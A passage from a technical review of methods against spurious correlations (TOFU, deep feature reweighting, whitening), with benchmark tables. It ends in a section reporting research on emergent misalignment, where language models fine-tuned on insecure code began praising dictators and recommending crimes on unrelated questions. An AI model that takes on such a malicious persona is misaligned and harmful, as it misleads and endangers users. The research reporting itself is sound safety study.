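A corollary that the proof relies on has reversed inequality signs in the published paper. It states that among examples with label 1, the average of Z is higher for mistakes than for correct predictions. The derivation below it reaches the opposite inequality, which is correct. In the earlier two-feature example, where x₂ always equals the label in environment 1 and does so 90% of the time in environment 2, the examples with label 1 that f₁ classifies correctly in environment 2 all have x₂ = 1, and its mistakes all have x₂ = 0. The proof of the theorem uses the misprinted sign, but the theorem still holds because it only needs the two averages to differ.

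The last assumption leaves a larger gap. The theorem covers only classifiers from the environment with the stronger correlation, but the algorithm uses both orders, since nobody knows in advance which environment that is. The coloured digits show what happens in the order that the proof leaves out. Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour agrees 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. With predictions drawn at random, as in the proof, the two orders give these splits:

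| Classifier trained where colour agrees | Applied where colour agrees | Colour agrees: correct predictions | Colour agrees: mistakes | Shape agrees: correct predictions | Shape agrees: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 95% | 31% | 80% | 58% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 69% | 83% | 44% |

The theorem's inequality holds in both rows because colour differs between correct predictions and mistakes. But shape differs too, and in the second row it differs more than colour does (39 points against 26). The triplet loss rewards any feature that separates the two parts, so f_Z could also encode shape. The theorem does not rule this out, because it shows that the split reflects Z but not that it reflects only Z.

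Real classifiers usually output the more likely label instead of drawing one at random, which helps here. Colour is the stronger clue in both environments, so both classifiers predict from colour alone. Every mistake is then a picture with a misleading colour, and shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both parts.

Label noise hurts TOFU when the stable feature is the stronger clue. The mistakes are then the examples whose labels do not match their shape, so f_Z would learn shape and treat it as the unstable feature. The theorem's formal statement has no condition on label noise, but in practice noise limits TOFU in the same way as it limits Predict then Interpolate. Completely clean labels can cause a different problem, because a classifier that had learned the stable feature perfectly would make no mistakes to learn from.

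### Results on the twelve transfers

Bao and colleagues report that TOFU came close to the oracle on all 12 transfers where reuse, fine-tuning and multitask training did little better than ERM, or did worse.

| Source → target | ERM | TOFU | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd → even digits | 12.3% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Even → odd digits | 9.7% | 66.8% | 67.8% |
| Look → aroma | 55.5% | 75.9% | 77.3% |
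| Look → palate | 46.9% | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| Aroma → look | 63.9% | 80.9% | 80.1% |
| Aroma → palate | 46.9% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Palate → look | 63.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Palate → aroma | 55.5% | 76.9% | 77.3% |
| Cancer risk → carriers | 79.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Carriers → cancer risk | 71.6% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Waterfowl → seabirds | 81.8% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Seabirds → waterfowl | 75.1% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
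| Average | 55.2% | 79.3% | 79.6% |

TOFU's average is 22.9 points above that of multitask training, the best of the standard transfer methods. TOFU also worked when palate was the source task, even though the source models meant to be stable had scored below 60% on that task. It does not need a good source classifier because it uses the environment classifiers' mistakes, and a classifier that relies heavily on the artificial word makes many informative ones.

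After training only on odd digits, f_Z separated the even digits perfectly by colour, the unstable feature, in a two-dimensional plot of its representation. The version that compared examples regardless of label did not produce a perfect separation.

The experimental design favours TOFU in two ways. The source and target tasks share an unstable feature by construction, and TOFU and the oracle chose their models by accuracy on the worst group or cluster, while the other methods used average accuracy. For aroma, TOFU and the oracle both reached at least 75% with a single target environment, while a model trained with Predict then Interpolate on two environments reached about 68%. Bao and colleagues attribute this difference to the selection rule. The baselines have no clusters to which they could apply that rule, so better selection is a real advantage of TOFU, but the 22.9 points do not measure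 the effect of the training objective alone.

### Eyeglasses and blond hair

A test on the celebrity faces is closer to real use because the spurious correlations were already in the data. The source task was to recognise eyeglasses, and the target task was to recognise blond hair. The two environments were older people, with about 18,000 training images for the source task, and younger people, with about 63,000. The target classifier could train only on about 18,000 images of older people.

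The data set has 40 labelled attributes. Bao and colleagues left out hair colour and age and used each of the other 38 in turn to divide the test faces into four groups, such as blond men, other men, blond women and other women. No method had access to these attributes during training. For each attribute, they recorded the accuracy in the worst group and the plain average accuracy over the four groups, then averaged each measure over the 38 attributes.

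The comparison includes source models trained with Predict then Interpolate and with three methods that match features across environments. DANN is the domain-adversarial method described earlier, C-DANN applies the same idea within each class, and MMD matches the means and covariances of the features. The comparison also includes five methods that use only the target data. M-ADA generates examples designed to be difficult and adds them to the training data, and DG-MMLD repeatedly clusters the data into domains and learns features that hide an example's domain.

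| Method | Worst group | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 61.01% | 85.07% |
| Reuse, Predict then Interpolate | 47.58% | 64.14% |
| Reuse, DANN | 55.27% | 72.31% |
| Reuse, C-DANN | 53.22% | 68.56% |
| Reuse, MMD | 50.61% | 61.27% |
| Fine-tuning, Predict then Interpolate | 63.07% | 85.27% |
| Fine-tuning, DANN | 50.60% | 80.49% |
| Fine-tuning, C-DANN | 62.03% | 85.57% |
| Fine-tuning, MMD | 66.80% | 86.81% |
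| Multitask training | 64.37% | 85.21% |
| EIIL | 57.62% | 83.22% |
| GEORGE | 63.34% | 85.04% |
| LfF | 42.52% | 62.04% |
| M-ADA | 54.55% | 80.77% |
| DG-MMLD | 55.69% | 83.51% |
| TOFU | 84.86% | 91.71% |

TOFU beats the best baseline by 18 points in worst-group accuracy and by 5 points in average accuracy over groups. It has the highest worst-group accuracy for 36 of the 38 attributes. The exceptions are chubbiness, where it ties with ERM at 57.1%, and eyeglasses, where GEORGE is slightly better. When the hidden attribute is gender, TOFU raises worst-group accuracy from ERM's 22.9% to 66.7%.

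Some of the worst groups are very small, which inflates the difference. On goatees, six of the 16 methods scored exactly 0% and the other ten scored at least 52%, as we would expect if the test data contain only one or two blond people with a goatee. ERM scored 0% on five attributes, all involving facial hair or neckties. Without those five, the averages are 84.9% for TOFU, 70.5% for GEORGE and 70.3% for ERM. TOFU's advantage over ERM falls from 24 points to 15, which is still substantial.

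Better model selection does not explain all of TOFU's advantage either. Bao and colleagues tried six combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for TOFU, and the average worst-group accuracy ranged from 70.9% to 84.9%. The cluster-based rule picked the best of the six, but even the worst beat every baseline.

The clusters' success is harder to explain, because they matched the hidden attributes only loosely. Among people who were not blond, the proportion of men differed by 14 percentage points between TOFU's two clusters, whereas a perfect division by gender would give a difference of 100. The difference was 12 points for arched eyebrows and 13 for attractiveness. EIIL's clusters differed by at most 2 points on each of the three attributes, so TOFU's were more informative, but neither method came close to recovering the true groups. TOFU's clusters may have worked so well because f_Z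 captures a mixture of many attributes, so that each cluster overrepresents several difficult kinds of face at once.

Bao and colleagues have released their code and data, with a script for one transfer in each data set, but no one seems to have published an independent replication.

### When the tasks do not share the unstable feature

Bao and colleagues name the need for shared unstable features as a major limitation. Suppose a photographer's watermark also appears on 90% of the sheep photographs and 10% of the antelope photographs, but on no cow photographs. f_Z was never trained to respond to watermarks, so it clusters the sheep by background. If the watermark is independent of the background given the animal, it appears on 90% of the sheep in both clusters. A classifier that relies on the watermark is then right 90% of the time in every cluster, so group DRO does not penalize it for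 doing so.

Removing only the shared feature can make matters worse. *MiMu* (2025) cites earlier work in which models used several shortcuts at once and mitigating one amplified the others. Much of the evidence on correction methods cannot show this effect, because researchers often study one unstable feature at a time. Delzer and Bender's comparison, for example, takes this approach, though they note that several can be active together.

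*Transfer of Machine Learning Fairness across Domains* (2019) studies the related question of whether treating men and women equally in one domain helps a classifier treat Black and white people equally in another. The paper assumes a small amount of target data and looks for conditions under which the unfairness in the source domain bounds the unfairness in the target domain. TOFU has no such bound, so someone who uses it on tasks with different unstable features gets no warning that it has failed.

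Several source tasks can help if each reveals part of the problem. Bao and colleagues also tested TOFU by transferring from three tasks, each with two digits and a different pair of colours, to a task with the digits 6, 7 and 8 in all three colours.

| Colours in the source tasks | TOFU on the target |
|---|---|
| Red and blue | 57.3% |
| Red and green | 57.8% |
| Blue and green | 49.8% |
| Red and blue; red and green | 52.9% |
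| Red and blue; blue and green | 53.4% |
| Red and green; blue and green | 53.4% |
| All three pairs | 72.3% |

ERM scored 26.8% and an oracle 72.7%. Two source tasks were no better than one, even though any two of them cover all three colours. Bao and colleagues explain that a network can learn to tell red from blue and red from green without learning to tell blue from green, because no training example requires it to. The source tasks therefore have to contain every value of the unstable feature and also contrast the values that the target classifier might confuse with the label.

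The opposite problem arises when a feature is unstable in the source task but legitimate in the target. Suppose colour was unstable in the source task, and the target task is to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If colour agrees with ripeness 95% of the time and shape 60%, TOFU would cluster the ripe tomatoes into red and green ones and require equal performance on both. With accurate clusters, the best classifier by this standard uses shape alone and is right 60% of the time instead of 95%. Bao and colleagues assume this case does not occur. Nobody can confirm that assumption from the target data, so someone who understands both tasks has to judge whether it holds.

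Transfer is also harder when target inputs look unlike the source inputs, because f_Z still has to recognise the unstable feature in them. A network that learned to tell grass from sand in daylight photographs may not be able to do so in infrared images from a wildlife camera. Bao and colleagues did not test this, since each of their transfers stayed within one data set.

### How often do tasks share unstable features?

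There is little evidence on the premise itself. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, the multitask training study that warned about labels such as animal and season, notes that existing multitask data sets do not record exactly how the confounding factors change. This makes it hard to measure how many unstable features two real tasks share.

Networks can carry a bias from one task to another that shares it. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023) trains a network on a sequence of tasks, using small photographs in which colour is spuriously linked to some classes. If the first task has this colour bias, the network tends to pick up a colour bias in the second task more readily. The overlap between tasks that makes TOFU possible can therefore make ordinary sequential training worse.

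Two biases can have similar representations in one network but not in another. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies biases in which a cue in the prompt sways a language model's answer. The paper trains probes to detect one such bias from the model's internal representation, then tests them on others. Among four related biases in a Qwen model, the probes transferred well, with an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. For the same four biases in a Llama model, the average was 0.55, and only two of the 12 transfers were clearly better than chance. TOFU does not depend on what an existing model encodes because it trains its own representation, but methods that borrow a bias direction from an already trained model would do well on the Qwen model and poorly on the Llama model.

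### Later methods that carry such knowledge across

Other methods also transfer knowledge of what to ignore, but obtain it differently. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022) presents FairDA, for cases where a sensitive attribute such as gender is recorded in the source domain but not in the target domain. FairDA learns to estimate the attribute in the target domain, using adversarial training to account for the difference between the domains, and then trains a classifier to be fair with respect to the estimates. The paper gives a theoretical argument that fairness on estimated attributes can produce fairness in the target domain. FairDA addresses the difference between domains, which TOFU does not, but it needs source labels for the attribute, while TOFU needs only environments.

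*Towards Faithful Explanations* (2024) applies the idea to text classifiers that also select the words that justify a prediction. People have marked the right words in part of the data, which makes it possible to identify shortcut words. The method trains one network to predict the label from the shortcuts, and a second to reproduce the first network's internal representation from the whole text. On unmarked texts, it then pushes predictions based on the reproduced representation towards a uniform distribution, so that the shortcuts stop indicating any label. The final predictor shares the second network's weights, which transfers the knowledge to it.

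The more recent *When Prompts Interact* (2026) works on the weights directly. It adapts a language model by training a soft prompt, a short list of adjustable numbers placed before the text. The change in those numbers is treated as a vector that represents what the model has learned. After training a prompt for the task, the method uses a linear approximation of the model around that prompt to compute a second vector for the confounder, then subtracts it. The linear approximation is meant to keep the subtraction from damaging useful features. The method takes little compute, but it requires knowing the confounder and isolating it well enough that subtraction removes little else.

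Classes within a single data set can also act as source and target. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied changes to an image, such as in lighting or background, that should not affect its class. Networks learned to ignore these changes for classes with many examples, but much less so for classes with few, even when training balanced the classes. Performance improved when a generative model learned the changes and could apply them to images from the small classes. As with TOFU, the knowledge did not spread through shared weights, but helped once a separate model represented it explicitly.

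Another approach is to transfer knowledge of the stable features instead. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a specialist teacher network on cleaner data and uses its intermediate layers to guide a student that learns from biased data. This method does not need to represent the unstable features, but the teacher must already know the target task. The guidance is also less effective if the teacher's own data contain shortcuts, and the most easily identifiable shortcuts do the most harm.

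### Rivals that need no source task

In *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, Bao and Barzilay (2022) returned to the harder problem of using the target data alone. Their algorithm looks for a split of the data set into training and test parts such that a classifier trained on the training part fails on the test part. It repeatedly moves correctly predicted examples out of the test part, leaving those that the classifier gets wrong. The resulting splits often match biases that people had already identified, and group DRO can use them as groups. But the examples left in the test part may also be difficult because they are mislabelled or because a stable feature is weak in them.

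Li, Liu and Ren (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, instead assume that examples affected by spurious features are more spread out in a network's representation. They report worst-group gains of more than 20 points over ERM on image and text benchmarks. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) gets outside knowledge from a broader label, such as "bird" for both waterbirds and landbirds. The features that identify a bird are in the bird, not the lake behind it, so the broader label can help separate the bird's features from the background's. This method needs no source environments and is designed to work even if some groups are missing from the training data. It would not help if the spurious feature were also correlated with the broader label.

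Words can also describe the groups. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) finds keywords associated with a classifier's mistakes. For a cat and dog classifier trained mostly on indoor cats and outdoor dogs, the keywords included "street" for cats and "room" for dogs. According to *ViG-Bias* (2024), the method then uses CLIP to sort the training images by these keywords and retrains the classifier with group DRO. *ViG-Bias* adds visual explanations to improve the keywords. These explanations show which parts of an image a classifier uses. The table gives worst-group accuracy for cats and dogs as outdoor cats and indoor dogs become rarer.

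| Weight of the rare groups | ERM | Groups from keywords | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50.0% | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| 6% | 47.9% | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| 1% | 37.5% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

The inferred groups are nearly as good as the true ones, though neither fully makes up for a shortage of exceptions. In a ten-class version, the keywords improved on ERM by only about two points. The keywords describe where a classifier fails, so a person who reads "street" can judge whether a street should matter. There may be no suitable word for a hospital's scanning habits, and a source task with two hospitals would be more useful there.

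Methods that also avoid retraining have so far achieved less. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) identifies biased concepts inside a frozen model and corrects for them as the model makes predictions, without group labels. This raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on the celebrity faces. Group DRO reaches 91.4% and 88.9%, though with a larger network on Waterbirds.

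## Retraining the last layer on a small balanced sample

TOFU and group DRO train a whole new classifier, but replacing only the last layer is often enough. This works because a network trained with ERM usually learns the stable features even when it does not rely on them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this on Waterbirds in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They made versions of the training set with different shares of birds on their usual background, fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network on each with ERM, and measured worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey.

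| Training birds on their usual background | Ordinary test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row never saw a waterbird on land or a landbird on water during training. It misclassified most of the worst group in ordinary images, but it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data.

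Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same results when they reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the unstable feature, so the networks do not simply rely more on backgrounds than on birds. With a 95% correlation between the two, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

They also found that a network's score for a complete picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions are nearly separate, a new last layer can keep the bird's contribution and drop the background's.

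### Decoding the harder half of an image

The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may have come from pretraining. To test networks trained from scratch, Kirichenko and colleagues used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The top digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

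When the two halves of the training images were perfectly correlated, the networks relied on the top digit and scored 0% in the worst group. The researchers then froze each network and fitted a logistic regression to its representation, using images in which the two halves were unrelated. If this classifier can identify the bottom half, the representation must contain information about that half.

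At 95% and 99%, decoded accuracy for all three kinds of image almost matched that of a network trained with the top half blacked out. At 100%, decoding still worked well for digits and clothes but failed for cars and trucks.

Successful decoding does not prove that a network learned the bottom half during training, because features learned for one picture can also work for another. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a last layer to the complete images. This control reached an accuracy of 92.5% for the second digit, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. Networks trained with a perfect correlation clearly beat it only for the second digit, with 99%. The networks for clothes and vehicles may therefore have learned little that was specific to the bottom half. This fits Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can ignore a harder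 feature when a simple one always works. But exceptions in 1% of the training images were enough for a network to learn the harder feature.

### Deep feature reweighting

The repair that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set, without group labels.
2. Take held-out data with group labels, keep every example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
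3. Compute the representation Φ(x) of these examples, rescale each of its numbers to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a new last layer from scratch.

The researchers repeat the last two steps with ten different random draws and average the weights. Each fit solves

minimise over w and b: average of ℓ(w·Φ(x) + b, y) + λ Σₖ |wₖ|,

where b is a constant and the average runs over the balanced sample. The penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero. This helps when there are more weights than examples, as on Waterbirds, where the representation has 2,048 numbers and the balanced sample has about 500 images. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy there was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. To choose λ, the only setting they tune in the refit, they fit the layer on half of the held-out data and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half.

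The table compares DFR with ERM and group DRO on four benchmarks.

| Data | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: DFR | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Celebrity faces (blond or not) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

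DFR beats group DRO or comes within three points of it on every data set, although group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set. DFR's average accuracy is up to five points lower than ERM's, because the unstable feature helps on data like the training data.

The quality of the original classifier matters little. With one poor set of training settings, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 24.1% on Waterbirds, and DFR raised it to 88.0%.

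It matters more that the balanced sample is new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the sample from the training set, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 80.7% on the faces and from 70.1% to 58.0% on the comments. The network represents rare examples differently once it has fitted them, so a last layer fitted to those examples is less suited to new ones in the test data. When the researchers withheld the rare groups from the first stage and used them only to fit the last layer, accuracy recovered to 89.0% and 66.5%. Someone with only a few examples from the rare groups may therefore do better to save them for the last layer than to train the whole network on them.

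### How much balanced data it takes

The balanced sample for Waterbirds is about a tenth the size of the training set. For the faces, the number of blond men limits the sample size. Holstege and colleagues list 182 of them among 19,867 validation images, so each balanced draw contains four times 182, or 728, faces. To find those 182 men, someone has to check the gender of all 3,056 blond people in the validation set, many more than end up in the sample.

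The DFR paper attaches the Waterbirds group sizes to the wrong groups. Its description implies that the training set has 3,498 waterbirds on water and only 56 landbirds on water. In the original data set, as Sagawa and colleagues describe it, the 56 images are of waterbirds on land, and the largest group is landbirds on land. The error does not affect the reported accuracies, but anyone who relied on the description to collect more images of the rarest group would collect landbirds on water instead of waterbirds on land.

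A small sample is also a reason not to retrain the earlier layers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy was 35.6%. Fine-tuning every layer from ImageNet weights on the same images gave 89.3%, still below DFR.

Retraining the last layer can use only the features the network has already learned. With ImageNet features and no further training on the faces, retraining the last layer on balanced data reached 73.1%, about 15 points less than after fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch reached 53.9% after DFR, presumably because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features for birds.

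Retraining the last layer was similarly limited in a test on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had found that ImageNet networks often follow texture when it conflicts with shape, as in an image of a cat with elephant skin. The standard network followed shape in 21.4% of such conflicts. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

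### Why the same representation can fail or succeed

As an algorithm, DFR is a form of reuse, and reuse did worse on average than ERM in Bao and colleagues' transfers. DFR differs from the reuse they tested in the data used to train the last layer.

In the earlier example, the representation consists of two numbers, shape and greenness, and shape agrees with the sheep label 80% of the time. Training on the ordinary target data gave greenness the larger weight, and accuracy in the new place was 10%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced sample leaves the representation unchanged, but greenness now agrees with the label only half the time, so its weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Shape keeps its weight of 1.39, and accuracy in the new place rises to 80%.

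In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) made a similar comparison with real networks. They trained 18-layer networks to recognise blond hair with several methods, froze them and fitted new last layers. Layers fitted to balanced data scored roughly 79% to 84% in the worst group, whichever method had trained the network. Layers fitted to the ordinary training data scored 40.0% on the ERM network and 40.7% on the group DRO network, though the two kinds of layer were also fitted with different optimisers, so the data may not explain the entire gap. With its original last layer, the group DRO network scored 86.3%. As Izmailov and colleagues had found on Waterbirds, its robustness was mostly in the last layer, which is discarded when the network is reused.

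A robust cow classifier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for telling sheep from antelopes. An ordinary network is enough if someone can supply a few hundred pictures in which each animal appears equally often on grass and sand, but that person has to know that the background is the problem.

### When ordinary training resumes

DFR leaves the unstable feature in the representation, so later training can make the network rely on it again. Deng and colleagues tested this by training their networks with ERM for another 30 passes over the original face data. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this extra training, and the result of freezing each network and fitting a new last layer to the ordinary data.

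| Method | Before | After 30 more passes | Frozen network, new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| DFR | 80.6% | 43.7% | 42.2% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 42.6% | 40.7% |
| DFR with alignment penalty | 81.9% | 63.5% | 44.4% |
| Group DRO with alignment penalty | 88.0% | 44.4% | 64.1% |

DFR lost almost all of its gain, but so did group DRO, which had trained every layer, so this loss is a weak reason to prefer group DRO. Anyone who updates a repaired network on ordinary data will probably need to refit the last layer afterwards.

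The alignment penalty in the last two rows is the remedy that Deng and colleagues propose. Write μ(c, 1) and μ(c, 0) for the average representations of class c with and without the unstable attribute. During training, the method adds a multiple of

(1/C) Σ_c ‖μ(c, 1) − μ(c, 0)‖² / d

to the loss, where C is the number of classes and d the length of the representation. This pulls blond men towards blond women, and other men towards other women. It needs attribute labels throughout the training set, so it gives up DFR's main practical advantage.

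The penalty's benefits are also inconsistent. With DFR, it helped when the whole network kept training but barely helped a new last layer. With group DRO, the pattern was reversed. The 63.5% for DFR is particularly uncertain, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs. In the group DRO representation, the penalty lowered a linear probe's accuracy at identifying gender from 92.5% to 72.2%, so it weakened the gender information without erasing it.

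Deng and colleagues also tried transferring the blond-hair networks to another task, recognising smiles. They froze the networks and fitted a last layer to ordinary data for that task.

| Method used for the blond-hair network | Worst group on smiles | With alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| DFR | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| Group DRO | 74.0% | 79.6% |
| JTT | 71.3% | 68.0% |
| LfF | 71.0% | 70.2% |

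Without the penalty, the group DRO network was no better than the ERM network as a starting point. This agrees with Bao and colleagues' finding that robustness in the source task does not carry over when a network is reused. The penalty helped some networks and hurt others, and Deng and colleagues suggest that some facial features linked to gender may be useful for recognising smiles.

A network that suppresses gender can also lose related information. Accuracy at detecting lipstick from the group DRO representation fell from 88.4% to 67.8% when the penalty was added, which would be a serious loss if the next task were to recognise make-up.

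### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) challenge DFR most directly in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They applied it to photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, have coloured patches stuck to the skin. To create the missing group, they added patches to 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

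| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, added patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point improvement for the group that was worst under ERM. But benign lesions without a patch became the worst group after DFR, so the lowest accuracy in any group rose by only 13 points, from 64.4% to 77.7%.

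The patches may have little to do with this gain. Under ERM, adding a patch to a malignant lesion made almost no difference to accuracy (65.0% compared with 64.4%), so patches do not explain why the classifier missed so many cancers. A more likely reason is that benign training images outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one. Refitting on equal numbers would make the classifier more likely to predict cancer. This fits the results for the two groups without patches, where accuracy rose by 21 points on malignant lesions and fell by 17 points on benign ones.

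The 98.6% result on malignant lesions with patches is also suspicious because Le and colleagues added those patches artificially to both the refitting and test data. The new last layer may have learned to treat traces of the editing as signs of cancer.

Their second argument concerns individual neurons, the separate numbers in the representation. They mapped which parts of an image activated each neuron and found that some responded to the lesion, some to the patch, and some to both. DFR gave the patch neurons a weight of zero but kept some of the mixed ones. A mixed neuron could respond to the lesion when there was no patch and switch to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only scale such a neuron up or down, so it cannot remove the response to the patch while keeping the response to the lesion.

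This argument is more convincing than the accuracy figures, and it fits the earlier result that reuse on balanced data did not fully remove an inherited response to a yellow square. Le and colleagues caution that their activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not apply to other data sets. Their Waterbirds results closely match the original ones, with worst-group accuracy rising from 72.9% to 92.6%.

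### Doing without group labels

Kirichenko and colleagues answer the objection about group labels by pointing out that nearly all competing methods use them to choose settings. If the labels exist, it makes sense to train on them too. This is a fair defence of DFR in comparisons between methods, but it does not help someone who does not know which feature is unstable.

Automatic feature reweighting, a later variant, removes the need for a balanced sample. It refits the last layer on held-out data and gives more weight to examples that the ERM network predicts poorly. Holstege and colleagues tested a version that weights each example with label y in proportion to exp(−γp)/n_y, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct label and n_y is the number of examples with that label. They chose γ using worst-group accuracy, so tuning still required group labels. Like JTT, the method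 also assumes that the poorly predicted examples are the ones where the unstable feature is misleading.

Whitening, which removes the last layer's tendency to rely on features with large variance, needs no group labels. Holstege and colleagues tested it on fine-tuned networks by fitting a new last layer to the ordinary training data, with the classes weighted equally. They chose the strength of the weight penalty by validation accuracy averaged over classes.

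On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over the same procedure without it, and by 23.6 points over standardisation, which rescales each number separately but leaves the correlations between them. Whitening also brought a significant gain on the faces, but not on the sentence-contradiction task. Results were similar with more recent networks, except that standardisation did about as well as whitening on the faces.

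Adding whitening to DFR improved it further on Waterbirds and made no significant difference on the other two data sets. The Waterbirds validation set in these experiments was skewed like the training set and had only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced draw contained at most 52 images. With so little data, the last layer's inductive bias probably matters more than with 500 images.

These gains are consistent with the proof that input-label pairs alone cannot identify the stable features in general, because whitening succeeds only when an extra assumption holds. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the features with large variance are the spurious ones. This assumption suits Waterbirds, where the scenery fills most of the picture, better than the sentence task with its negation words.

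Waterbirds is also a favourable case because the bird fully determines the label. When labels are noisy and the unstable feature predicts them better than the stable one, as in the two-number example, whitening does not help but a balanced sample still does.

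## Fine-tuning large pretrained models when the unwanted pattern is unlabelled

Collecting a balanced sample requires knowing which feature to balance, and people who fine-tune large language models often don't know. The unwanted feature can also be in the answers rather than the input. For example, the training answers may happen to share a tone, a political slant or an attitude towards the user. The model learns this trait along with the task and may then show it when answering unrelated questions.

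The best-known case comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), who called the effect emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on coding requests answered with code that contained hidden security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 such examples are enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. Misaligned answers made up 20% of responses on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters.

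Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for teaching computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone does not explain it.

### Why the framing could matter

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain the result through personas, the kinds of author that a language model can imitate. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

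P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) P(p | x),

where p runs over the personas. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a malicious persona for every prompt, the change affects answers on every subject.

Suppose a model initially assigns a probability of 0.1% to the author of some code being a saboteur rather than an honest programmer, and that a saboteur is 100 times as likely to write a program with a hidden flaw. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a saboteur rises to 9% after one flawed program and 91% after two. If the user asked for flawed code to show a class, both authors would be equally likely to write it, so the probability stays at 0.1%. Gradient descent does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the example shows how training on identical code can change a model differently depending on what the user asked for.

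In this account, the fine-tuning set is a single environment in which the task and the trait always occur together, so Group DRO and JTT have no examples of the task without the trait to upweight.

Fine-tuning can produce an unwanted trait that nobody put in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless but unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this also led to misaligned answers. Such side effects would be hard to list in advance.

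The evidence is less clear than the persona account suggests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad generalisation as contested and notes that measured rates vary with the judge and the threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in answer length largely explained why misaligned models seemed to recover after a few good examples. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model, the educational control did not lower the rate of misaligned answers. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%.

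### Finding the trait in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose a method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), that needs no label for the trait. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each weight matrix W frozen and trains a simpler matrix ΔW to add to it. A singular value decomposition splits this update into terms of decreasing size:

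ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction v in the matrix's input and writes along one direction u in its output. GRASP then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA.
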